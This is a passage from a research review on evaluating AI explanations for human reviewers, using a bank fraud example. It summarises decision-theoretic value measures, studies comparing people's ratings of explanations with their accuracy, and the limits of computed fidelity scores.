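| B, if reviewers miss less fraud | 3 | 13 | $1,940 |

B's extra reviewing time costs about $22 per 100 payments, which hardly matters here. In the second row, the bank loses $500 more with B than with A, even though B is more accurate. Using the break-even calculation with a single price, the bank would have chosen B, because the average error with A costs about $129, far more than the break-even price of $11. In the third row, B saves $380 with the same overall accuracy and time.

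The bank's managers may not need to agree on exact costs. In the second row, B has three more missed frauds and five fewer refusals than A, so B's errors cost less only if a missed fraud costs less than 1.7 times as much as a refusal. Managers who disagree about whether the ratio is 3 or 6 can still agree on A. When the ranking changes within the plausible range, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over that range, and their software does this for classifiers.

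The share of payments that are fraudulent can also reverse the verdict. In the second row, recall is 80% with A and 65% with B, and the false positive rates are 17.5% and 11.25%. If these rates stayed the same but only 5% of payments were fraudulent, errors would cost $16.30 per payment with A and $13.80 with B. B would win because most payments would be legitimate, and reviewers using B refuse fewer of those.

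### Should ratings be part of the sum?

Ratings are arguably worth including because analysts have to work with the explanations all day and may ignore ones they dislike. They might also be more likely to leave their jobs if the tool is unpleasant to use.

There is no natural way to decide how many errors a higher rating is worth. Suppose a bank gives accuracy a weight of 50%, speed 30% and usefulness ratings 20%, with accuracy scaled from 50% to 100% and ratings from 1 to 5. One extra rating point then offsets a loss of five percentage points of accuracy, so a friendlier layout could get the higher score even if reviewers using it miss more fraud.

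Including ratings in a combined score can also count the same benefit twice. The UK guidance on options appraisal advises against using criteria where performance on one directly affects performance on another. If analysts rate the list as useful because it saves them 10 seconds, a sum that includes both time and usefulness counts that saving twice.

For most reviews, it is better to leave ratings out of the sum and use them in two other ways. They can help diagnose a problem, for example when the same entry in the list is linked to both low clarity ratings and long decision times. They can also be a condition for adoption. The bank could require that at least 80% of analysts say they understood the list, and rewrite any explanation that fails, however well it did on cost. If analysts leave because they dislike a tool, the bank can add the cost of replacing them directly to the sum.

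### Measuring how much an explanation could help

Expected cost can show that B is $5 per payment better than A, but not whether $5 is most of what any explanation could achieve or a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, supply that comparison using decision theory. Their method starts by specifying:

- the states, which are the possible facts that the reviewer doesn't know, such as whether the payment is fraudulent;
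- the actions, such as releasing or refusing the payment;
- the utility, u(a, s), which is how good action a is when the state is s;
- the probability of each state, and how it relates to the information available.

The researchers then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities, updates them correctly on any information V, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The rational benchmark is this reasoner's average result:

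R(V) = average over v of [the maximum over a of E(u(a, s) | V = v)]

The baseline, R(∅), is the best result without any information about the individual case, which means taking the same action every time:

R(∅) = the maximum over a of E(u(a, s))

Let X be the features of the case and H the decisions that people make without the explanation. Let B₁ be people's average utility with the explanation and B₀ their average utility without it. Guo and colleagues define three values:

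- theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)
- human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)
- behavioural value = B₁ − B₀

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from using the features. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's existing decisions don't already capture. R(H) is the result for an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions. The behavioural value is the actual effect of showing people the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment.

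Suppose 15% of the bank's $100 payments are fraudulent, with the same error costs as before. Releasing everything costs $45 per payment and refusing everything costs $68, so the baseline is a loss of $45. Suppose also that a fifth of the payment records look unusual and 60% of those are fraudulent, while the rest look ordinary and 3.75% of those are fraudulent. An ideal reasoner would refuse the unusual payments and release the others, at a cost of $15.40 per payment.

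Analysts who see the fraud score but not the list catch half the frauds and refuse 10% of honest payments. With the list, they catch 60% and still refuse 10%.

| | Loss per payment |
|---|---|
| Baseline: release everything | $45.00 |
| Analysts without the list | $29.30 |
| Analysts with the list | $24.80 |
| Benchmark: ideal use of the payment record | $15.40 |

An ideal reasoner who saw only the analysts' decisions could do no better than follow them, so R(H) is a loss of $29.30. The theoretic value is $29.60, the human-complementary value $13.90 and the behavioural value $4.50, so the list has delivered about a third of the $13.90 that was still available. Utility here depends only on the action and the state, so the bank must subtract the cost of any extra reviewing time from the $4.50.

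The bank can calculate the theoretic value before it builds or tests any explanation. If the value is small compared with the baseline, even perfect use of the records would barely improve decisions, and the bank can skip the experiment.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Call the prediction Ŷ and the explanation Z. The explanation method takes X and Ŷ as inputs and returns Z. For any state s, the probability of observing all three is therefore:

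p(x, ŷ, z | s) = p(z | x, ŷ) × p(x, ŷ | s)

The first factor on the right is 1 for the explanation that the method returns and 0 for any other. It doesn't depend on s, so it cancels when the reasoner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of fraud. The reasoner therefore holds the same belief, takes the same action, and gets the same expected utility with or without the explanation.

The published proof of this result uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the first signal can't be more valuable than the second for any decision. Anyone with the features and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the explanation method, and anyone with all three can ignore the explanation. The two sets of information are therefore equally valuable, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). By the same argument, the prediction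 adds nothing if the reasoner already has every feature the model uses.

The proof assumes that the same inputs always produce the same explanation. LIME's output can vary at random, but the conclusion still holds because the randomness contains no information about whether the payment is fraudulent. The conclusion would not hold for a written rationale that included new facts, such as another bank's report of fraud from the same device.

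Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can help real analysts, who are not ideal reasoners. First, it can make information easier to use for people who get a distorted or incomplete picture from the features. For example, an analyst facing a hundred fields may miss the foreign delivery address, and a list that highlights it can help. Second, it can help people who have accurate beliefs but don't always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. They can use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is right and when to follow it.

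An explanation helps much less if the person knows nothing about the subject. Someone who doesn't know how delivery addresses relate to fraud can't tell whether the list makes sense. To help them, the explanation would have to include direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### The medical example and results with people

Guo and colleagues' medical example used hospital data that included chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. A doctor chooses whether to do a biopsy, an invasive test. The utility is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for one on a patient without it, and 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation could improve the doctor's decisions.

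The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and two methods that explain a decision by showing similar patients. The similar-patient explanations contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but all four contained far less than the full set of features. A doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray and other patient data.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the doctors' decisions captured little of the available gain. But the researchers inferred these decisions by applying rules to the radiologists' reports, and they used blood tests for heart problems to determine who had the disease. No doctor made a biopsy decision with any of the explanations, so the example doesn't measure behavioural value.

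For evidence on behaviour, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. Utility was simply accuracy:

| Task | What people saw | Behavioural value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words chosen by LIME | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
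| Hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of explanation | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of explanation | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The last two rows give the range of the four estimates. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretic value. All three explanations helped, but random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for LIME, so much of LIME's benefit may have come from something other than which words it highlighted.

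In the book and beer tasks, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions contained. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing results. That is plausible, but they did the analysis after the results were known.

A preregistered experiment on house prices gives more direct support. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two features, such as the year of remodelling, so that the AI could use them and people could not. Some participants saw SHAP values with the features that contributed most to the information people were missing highlighted. Their average error fell by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88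 for ordinary SHAP and 5.96 for no explanation.

The highlighting worked only when the AI used information that people lacked. With a second AI of similar accuracy that didn't use the disguised features, the error fell by 5.31 points. The researchers built this gap in people's knowledge into the task, so a bank would first have to find out what its own analysts overlook.

### Limits of the decision-theoretic method

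People may disagree about the utilities. In the biopsy example, a utility of 0.5 for no biopsy makes an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed disease, so doctors would do a biopsy only if the disease was more likely than not. Many would want to do one at a much lower probability. The researchers chose 0.5 for demonstration.

When people disagree about the utility, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose calculating the value at every probability where a person might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest result. If one of two sources of information does better at every switching point, it is better for any utility, but often neither does. The lowest result can also be close to zero, because someone who would refuse a payment at the slightest suspicion will refuse nearly everything, whatever the record contains. A bank would learn more from a plausible range of switching points,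 such as 10% to 30%.

The method also requires a ground truth, which live decisions usually don't provide for refused payments.

The benchmark is an estimate, and it can easily be too high. If each of 200 payment records is unique, a naive calculation will match every record to its known outcome, and the ideal reasoner will appear to make perfect decisions. To avoid this, the researchers group similar cases and check that the benchmark hardly drops on cases held back from the calculation. But grouping discards detail, so participants who see the original records may have information that the benchmark lacks, and the benchmark is then no longer a guaranteed upper limit. The researchers therefore recommend showing participants the grouped information, though this would make the bank's test less like its analysts' normal work.

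Analysts may also know things that are not in the data, such as what a customer said on the phone. The bank can check for this by adding the analysts' decisions to the features and recalculating the benchmark. If the benchmark rises, the original figure understated what is achievable, and the bank should use the higher one.

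## Do the explanations that reviewers rate highest also help them decide correctly?

Sometimes they do, but not reliably enough for a bank to choose an explanation by its ratings. In one experiment, most people preferred an explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In another, the explanation with the highest ratings also led to by far the most correct decisions. Researchers have begun to explain why the results differ.

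### The early warning

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares two common shortcuts for evaluating explanations with people's performance on a real decision. One shortcut is to ask people for ratings. The other is a simplified proxy task, in which people predict the AI's output instead of making the decision themselves.

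Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right on 18. For 12 plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar. For the other 12, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the answer, and 18 worked without the AI.

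| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, people preferred the list and trusted the AI more with it, but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer much less often with the list than with the similar plates. Overall accuracy works out nearly the same, at about 74% with the similar plates and 73% with the list, because the AI was right three times out of four.

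People rated the AI as more helpful with explanations than without them (3.78 against 3.26), and they were also more accurate with them (74% against 68%). A company could therefore have relied on the ratings to decide whether to show any explanation at all, but not to choose between the two kinds. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so these are unlikely to be due to chance.

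Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, unlike the majority online. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely. If so, people interviewed this way can favour a different explanation from the one they would choose in ordinary use.

People can also rate an explanation higher because it hides a fault in the model. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

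### The meta-analysis of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The meta-analysis included 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments supplied several effect sizes because they had several conditions.

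The effect size was Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If one group averages 75% correct, another averages 70%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about 0.5.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same kind of AI assistance for two tasks, and the AI alone was 73% accurate on both. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

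Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. But explanations could help on some tasks and do harm on others, leaving an average effect near zero. The results varied widely, and in the comparison with the better of the two, about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect this. Their result shows that adding an explanation doesn't reliably improve decisions, but they didn't analyse how people rated the explanations.

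*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the same papers, suggests that it may matter whether participants learn the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, g was 0.30, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

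Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The evidence for this is thin because only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. If the inference is right, explanations are less likely to help in fraud review, where feedback comes late or never.

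### Six formats for a model's reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and the researchers kept only the 27 that it solved correctly in every format. They then inserted a single error into some of the reasoning.

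In the error test, each participant read one problem in all six formats, some intact and some altered, and marked the step with the error, if there was one. Reporting an error in intact reasoning counted as a false alarm. On another problem, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would rely on each version and how easy it was to understand. At the end they chose an overall favourite.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Errors located | Reliance | Ease of understanding |
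|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

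People liked the plan best, but those who read it raised more false alarms and located far fewer of the errors than those who read plain step-by-step reasoning. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match how well each format helps them check for errors.

These results rest on small numbers. Thirteen people chose the plan as their favourite, against 11 for the next format. In the error test, each participant judged each format only once, so each format got at most 50 judgements, divided between intact and altered reasoning. The two false alarm rates are consistent with 5 in 26 and 2 in 26, and chance could easily produce a difference of three false alarms. The gap in locating errors is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

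The conclusion also depends on which question we count as the rating. Plain step-by-step reasoning came first for reliance and ease of understanding, which matches its performance. It also received the most votes (16) when Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect. But the plan received the most votes for reliability, confidence in a decision and overall favourite. The experiment is therefore better evidence against asking people for a general verdict at the end than against having them rate each format as they read it.

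### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, ran similar experiments on two very different tasks. In one, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT. In the other, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in both tasks. Each group of 20 saw one kind of support:

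| What people saw | Logic: accuracy | Logic: trust | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | not asked | 53.5% | not asked |
| With an explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 4.45 | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| With an explanation by human experts | 55.5% | 3.80 | not tested | not tested |
| With a heatmap of the puzzle | not tested | not tested | 55.0% | 3.67 |
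| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 4.00 | 60.5% | 4.54 |

On the logic questions, people who read the model-written explanations were the most accurate and gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. They were the only group to be right more often than the AI. They also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. This experiment had no group without AI, so we can't rule out that the 20 people with model-written explanations were better at logic to begin with, but it is very unlikely that this explains all of the 24-point gap.

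Explanations helped much less on the visual puzzles. Accuracy with the model-written text was only 3.5 points higher than with the AI's answer alone, a small gap for groups of 20. People who read the text agreed with more of the AI's correct answers than people who saw probabilities (84.2% versus 75.8%), but they recovered from fewer of its mistakes (16.2% versus 37.5%).

The "paradox" in the title comes mainly from a smaller study, in which explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. In that study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence was 3.66 out of 5 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

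Cohen and colleagues conclude that trust, confidence and perceived clarity are poor predictors of how well people perform with AI. Their data support this for confidence but suggest the opposite for trust and clarity. As the paper's results sections acknowledge, the type of support with the best trust and clarity ratings also had the highest accuracy in both larger experiments. Among the lower-rated types, trust and accuracy did not always match. On the logic questions, people given probabilities trusted the AI more than people given expert explanations but were right less often.

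### Persuasive explanations

If people follow explanations because they sound convincing, more forceful explanations should make people rely on the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this on 320 people, who judged either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made the predictions and explained them in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. For each task, three groups each saw one style, and a fourth saw only the prediction.

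The researchers hypothesized, in a preregistration, that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles, or between any of them and the prediction alone. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but it declined as the language became more forceful, perhaps because participants found the extreme versions unconvincing.

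More reliance on a mostly accurate AI should have raised accuracy, but people also followed more of its wrong predictions. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% to 24% when the explanation was persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. For a bank, the result for neutral explanations is more worrying, because even ordinary prose made people follow the AI more without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

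### Explanations with no content

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would accept one as a reason for a small inconvenience.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people learned to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their Social Security pensions. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read an actionable explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another read a placebic one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest read no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help.

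| | Actionable | Placebic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |
| Improvement from practice to test | 14.5% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

The actionable explanations led to significantly smaller errors than the placebic (empty) ones, which did no better than no explanation. The actionable explanations also led to significantly higher bonus payments than no explanation did, with bonuses rewarding answers within four years of the best age, but their advantage in the size of the error was not significant (p = 0.073).

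The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The paper treats this as evidence that satisfaction can't distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, but the score mostly measured satisfaction with the agent rather than with its explanations. A second score measured more directly whether people said the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. It was higher for the actionable explanations, but the result was too uncertain to show whether the two kinds differed. In the follow-up fraud experiment, professional analysts rated empty explanations well below real ones, so people who know the subject may be harder to satisfy.

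People who did well on the test rated the practice section and the explanations' helpfulness higher (correlations with error of −0.39 and −0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to error. Participants saw their test results before they answered the questionnaire, so some may have credited the explanations because they had done well.

### Fluency and the feeling of understanding

Fluent prose could make an explanation seem more useful than it is. Truss and colleagues found that adding text from a language model to charts raised ratings of perceived understanding by about 0.35 points and trust by about 0.26. But fluency can't be the main reason that ratings and performance diverge. Buçinca and colleagues found that they diverged in a comparison of photographs with lists of ingredients, neither of which contained fluent prose. And on the logic questions, reviewers made the best decisions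 when they had fluent text from a language model. The experiment on persuasive explanations can't show whether fluency matters, because all three styles were fluent and only their forcefulness varied.

There is better evidence that explanations make people overestimate how well they understand. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The three-step puzzle study found the same pattern. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Ratings collected after such a test should therefore be more realistic.

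This feeling explains why ratings can rise when accuracy doesn't, but not why people prefer the worse of two explanations. Participants in the food experiment felt they understood the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, yet most preferred the list.

### Whether the reader can check the explanation

Lim and colleagues cite an argument by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. This fits the different results on the two tasks in *The Persuasion Paradox*. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the text of the question, but has to turn a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. Cohen and colleagues attribute the different results to this extra mental work.

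It also fits the experiment on persuasive explanations. A paragraph about a student's absences and study time repeats facts the participant can already see, and nobody can verify from those facts that the student will pass. Participants learned the right answer after every decision, but even with this feedback, the explanations didn't improve their accuracy over 26 decisions.

But people may not check even when they can. People given ingredient lists as explanations still missed many of the AI's mistakes, even though an error such as bacon listed for a plate of beets is easy to see. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they had to decide on. The researchers suggest that people read the explanation instead of checking for themselves. A fraud analyst could similarly read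 that the device is new without opening the customer's history to see whether that is unusual.

The best of the proposed reasons why explanations help on some tasks but not others is that some explanations are easier to check. The support for this is indirect, because the logic questions and visual puzzles also differed in many other ways. A direct test would keep the explanation the same and vary only whether reviewers can consult the evidence. The design of *Show me the evidence* (2026) could be adapted for this. Participants judged factual claims with different kinds of explanation, or none, while the researchers varied whether the AI was right and how certain it was. For each decision, participants rated how useful the explanation was and reported whether they had relied on it, the evidence, the AI's verdict or their own knowledge. A bank could also log which records its analysts open,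 since people may misreport what they used.

### When people rate the answer instead of the explanation

People may also rate an explanation by whether they like the answer it supports. *When more precision is worse* (2026) notes that people's ratings of an AI's performance depend strongly on whether they agree with its decision.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that participants were less likely to believe the model's answer when they found certain explanations unhelpful. Most of the answers with those explanations were wrong, so this distrust made participants more accurate. The paper warns against treating their accuracy as a sign that the explanations were good. Ranking the types of explanation by accuracy also gave a different order from ranking them by helpfulness. Participants rated arguments that a model wrote after the answer, to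 support it, as the most helpful. The lowest-rated were the model's reasoning traces, the text it produced on the way to the answer, which participants found helpful only 56.5% of the time.

An average rating can favour an explanation that hides the AI's mistakes. Suppose a bank's fraud score is right on 90 of 100 payments. Analysts give explanation A an average of 4.5 when the score is right and 4.0 when it is wrong, because A makes wrong scores look reasonable. They give explanation B 4.2 when the score is right but only 2.0 when it is wrong, because B makes the mistake obvious and the explanation seems absurd to them. A's overall average is 4.45 and B's is 3.98. The bank would choose A, although B got its low ratings for exposing mistakes, which is what the bank wanted. If the bank knows which scores were right, it can detect this problem by averaging the ratings for right and wrong scores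 separately.

### The case for asking reviewers

The clearest advantage of ratings is that the bank can collect them without knowing the correct decision, so it can ask analysts about a refused payment on the same day. But ratings don't measure accuracy. To find out whether its own analysts decide more accurately with explanations they rate higher, the bank could mix in old payments with known outcomes and compare the ratings with the decisions on those payments.

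Reviewers can also identify faults that performance data would not explain. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), five participants who had solved problems with an AI partner complained that they couldn't tell why it made its moves. One suspected it of choosing incorrect moves on purpose. A low success rate would have shown that something was wrong, but not that people needed a commentary on the moves. Ratings can also help locate such problems. In the study by Truss and colleagues, the chart about the drivers of product quality had notably low ratings for understanding, and it was one of the two charts whose ratings improved most when text was added.

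It is less certain that ratings predict use. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to explanations and follow the AI's advice, but their experiments didn't test this. The nurse-scheduling study offers some evidence against it. Participants welcomed the explanations, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice or more trusting. Yet participants accepted no more of the advice with explanations than without, and they were no more confident in their decisions. However, the study tested whether people accepted advice during a session. A bank also needs to know whether analysts still open explanations after six months, which it can learn from its software logs.

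Ratings may predict trust better than they predict correct decisions, and more trust helps only if the AI is trustworthy. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that perceived explainability correlates strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. Silva and colleagues found the same pattern with their survey.

Reviewers also can't report what they have overlooked. An analyst who never looks at delivery addresses would have no reason to complain that the list leaves them out. Guo and colleagues propose running a pilot without explanations to find which useful information people's decisions don't reflect, then choosing explanations that supply it.

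For these reasons, the bank should be careful about using ratings to choose which explanations to include in a test of accuracy. A low rating is a good reason to revise an explanation, especially if analysts can say what confused them, but a poor reason to discard it. If Buçinca and colleagues had tested only the explanation that most people preferred, they would have dropped the one that helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

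## Can computed scores or simulated reviewers replace human ones?

Neither computed scores nor simulated reviewers can replace tests with people yet, but both can reduce the number of explanations that people have to test. The main reason to look for substitutes is that tests with people take so much time. The fraud experiments took three analysts away from their regular jobs, and every new explanation method or layout needs another test. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, produced 18 versions of explanations for film recommendations just by changing the instructions to a language model. They had other language models rate all 18 versions, but could feasibly test only five on people.

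### What computed scores measure

Computed scores are a form of functionally-grounded evaluation, so an evaluator can apply them to thousands of explanations without recruiting anyone. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed such scores or variants of them, and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Three of the main qualities they measure are:

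- fidelity, or faithfulness to the model, which about half of the 41 groups measure at least in part;
- stability, both under small changes to the case and when the method runs again on the same case;
- sparsity, or how few features the explanation uses (for a counterfactual, how few it changes).

Suppose the bank's fraud model also receives the hour of the payment but ignores it. As in the earlier example, the fraud score is 0.80 with a new device and a foreign address, 0.30 with only the new device, 0.20 with only the foreign address, and 0.10 with neither. One method correctly lists the device and the address. A faulty method lists the device and the hour. To test stability, the bank makes 20 small changes to the payment amount and counts how often each method's list stays the same.

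| | Correct list | Faulty list |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: fall in the score when the listed features take ordinary values | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fidelity: score when only the listed features keep their unusual values | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Stability: same list after a small change | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sparsity: number of features | 2 | 2 |

The faulty list is just as sparse and more stable, because a method can make the same mistake every time. The first fidelity test barely separates the two lists because the device and the address raise the score mostly in combination, so removing the device alone removes most of the risk. The second test clearly exposes the faulty list.

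Fidelity scores can disagree on real models too. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports that several fidelity scores ranked explanations similarly, but two others did not correlate with the rest. A bank should therefore not reject an explanation based on one fidelity score. Few of the scores that Dembinsky and colleagues collected have a pass mark.

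Software is still better suited than reviewers to checking fidelity. An analyst who sees "hour of payment" on the list can't tell whether the model really uses the hour or the list is wrong. The bank may need to fix the model if it does use the hour, but needs a different explanation method if it doesn't.

### Computed scores and people's ratings

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select the sentences supporting each answer. The leaderboard scores each system automatically by comparing its answers and selected sentences with ones people chose in advance. Seventy-five people rated the output of ten of these systems and five artificial systems. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

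The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive to weak or negative. This fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. The evidence for a trend is limited, with only ten real systems and five raters for each, but any supplier that tunes its explanations to a published score runs this risk.

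A more direct test, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026), had 167 people each rate 12 of 85 counterfactual explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The explanations came from three models, which predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers averaged the ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven computed scores.

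Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven computed scores correlated significantly with overall quality, at 0.31. This score measures whether the altered case is closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The correlations for the other six, including sparsity, were below 0.1 in absolute value.

The pattern also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity and three other scores had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings. For obesity, a partly different set of scores had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The researchers conclude that people preferred small changes in the mushroom task and more comprehensive ones in the obesity task. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlations imply the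 opposite preferences. The correlations are equally strong either way.

Combining scores hardly helped. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and tested the predictions on explanations they had held back. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. Even the best kind of model averaged −0.47. In the example they show in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and reached 0.33. Using more than three or four scores made predictions worse.

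Part of that deterioration may come from the small sample. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, a statistical model with seven inputs can easily fit noise, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Even so, a bank could not use a score with a weaker correlation than that to choose an explanation. The study also compared the scores with lay people's ratings, which are an unreliable guide to correct decisions.

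### What happens when an explanation is partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured what people could do rather than what they liked. The researchers also set how correct each explanation was, which is possible only when they know exactly what drives the output.

The researchers created line charts that moved up and down at random and added a peak or a valley at a random place in each. A simulated AI labelled a chart A if the added feature was a peak and B if it was a valley. Because the random movements were about as large as the feature, people could hardly find it unaided. A heatmap highlighted part of the line as the basis for the AI's decision. In the fully correct version, the highlight covered the added feature. In the others, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature.

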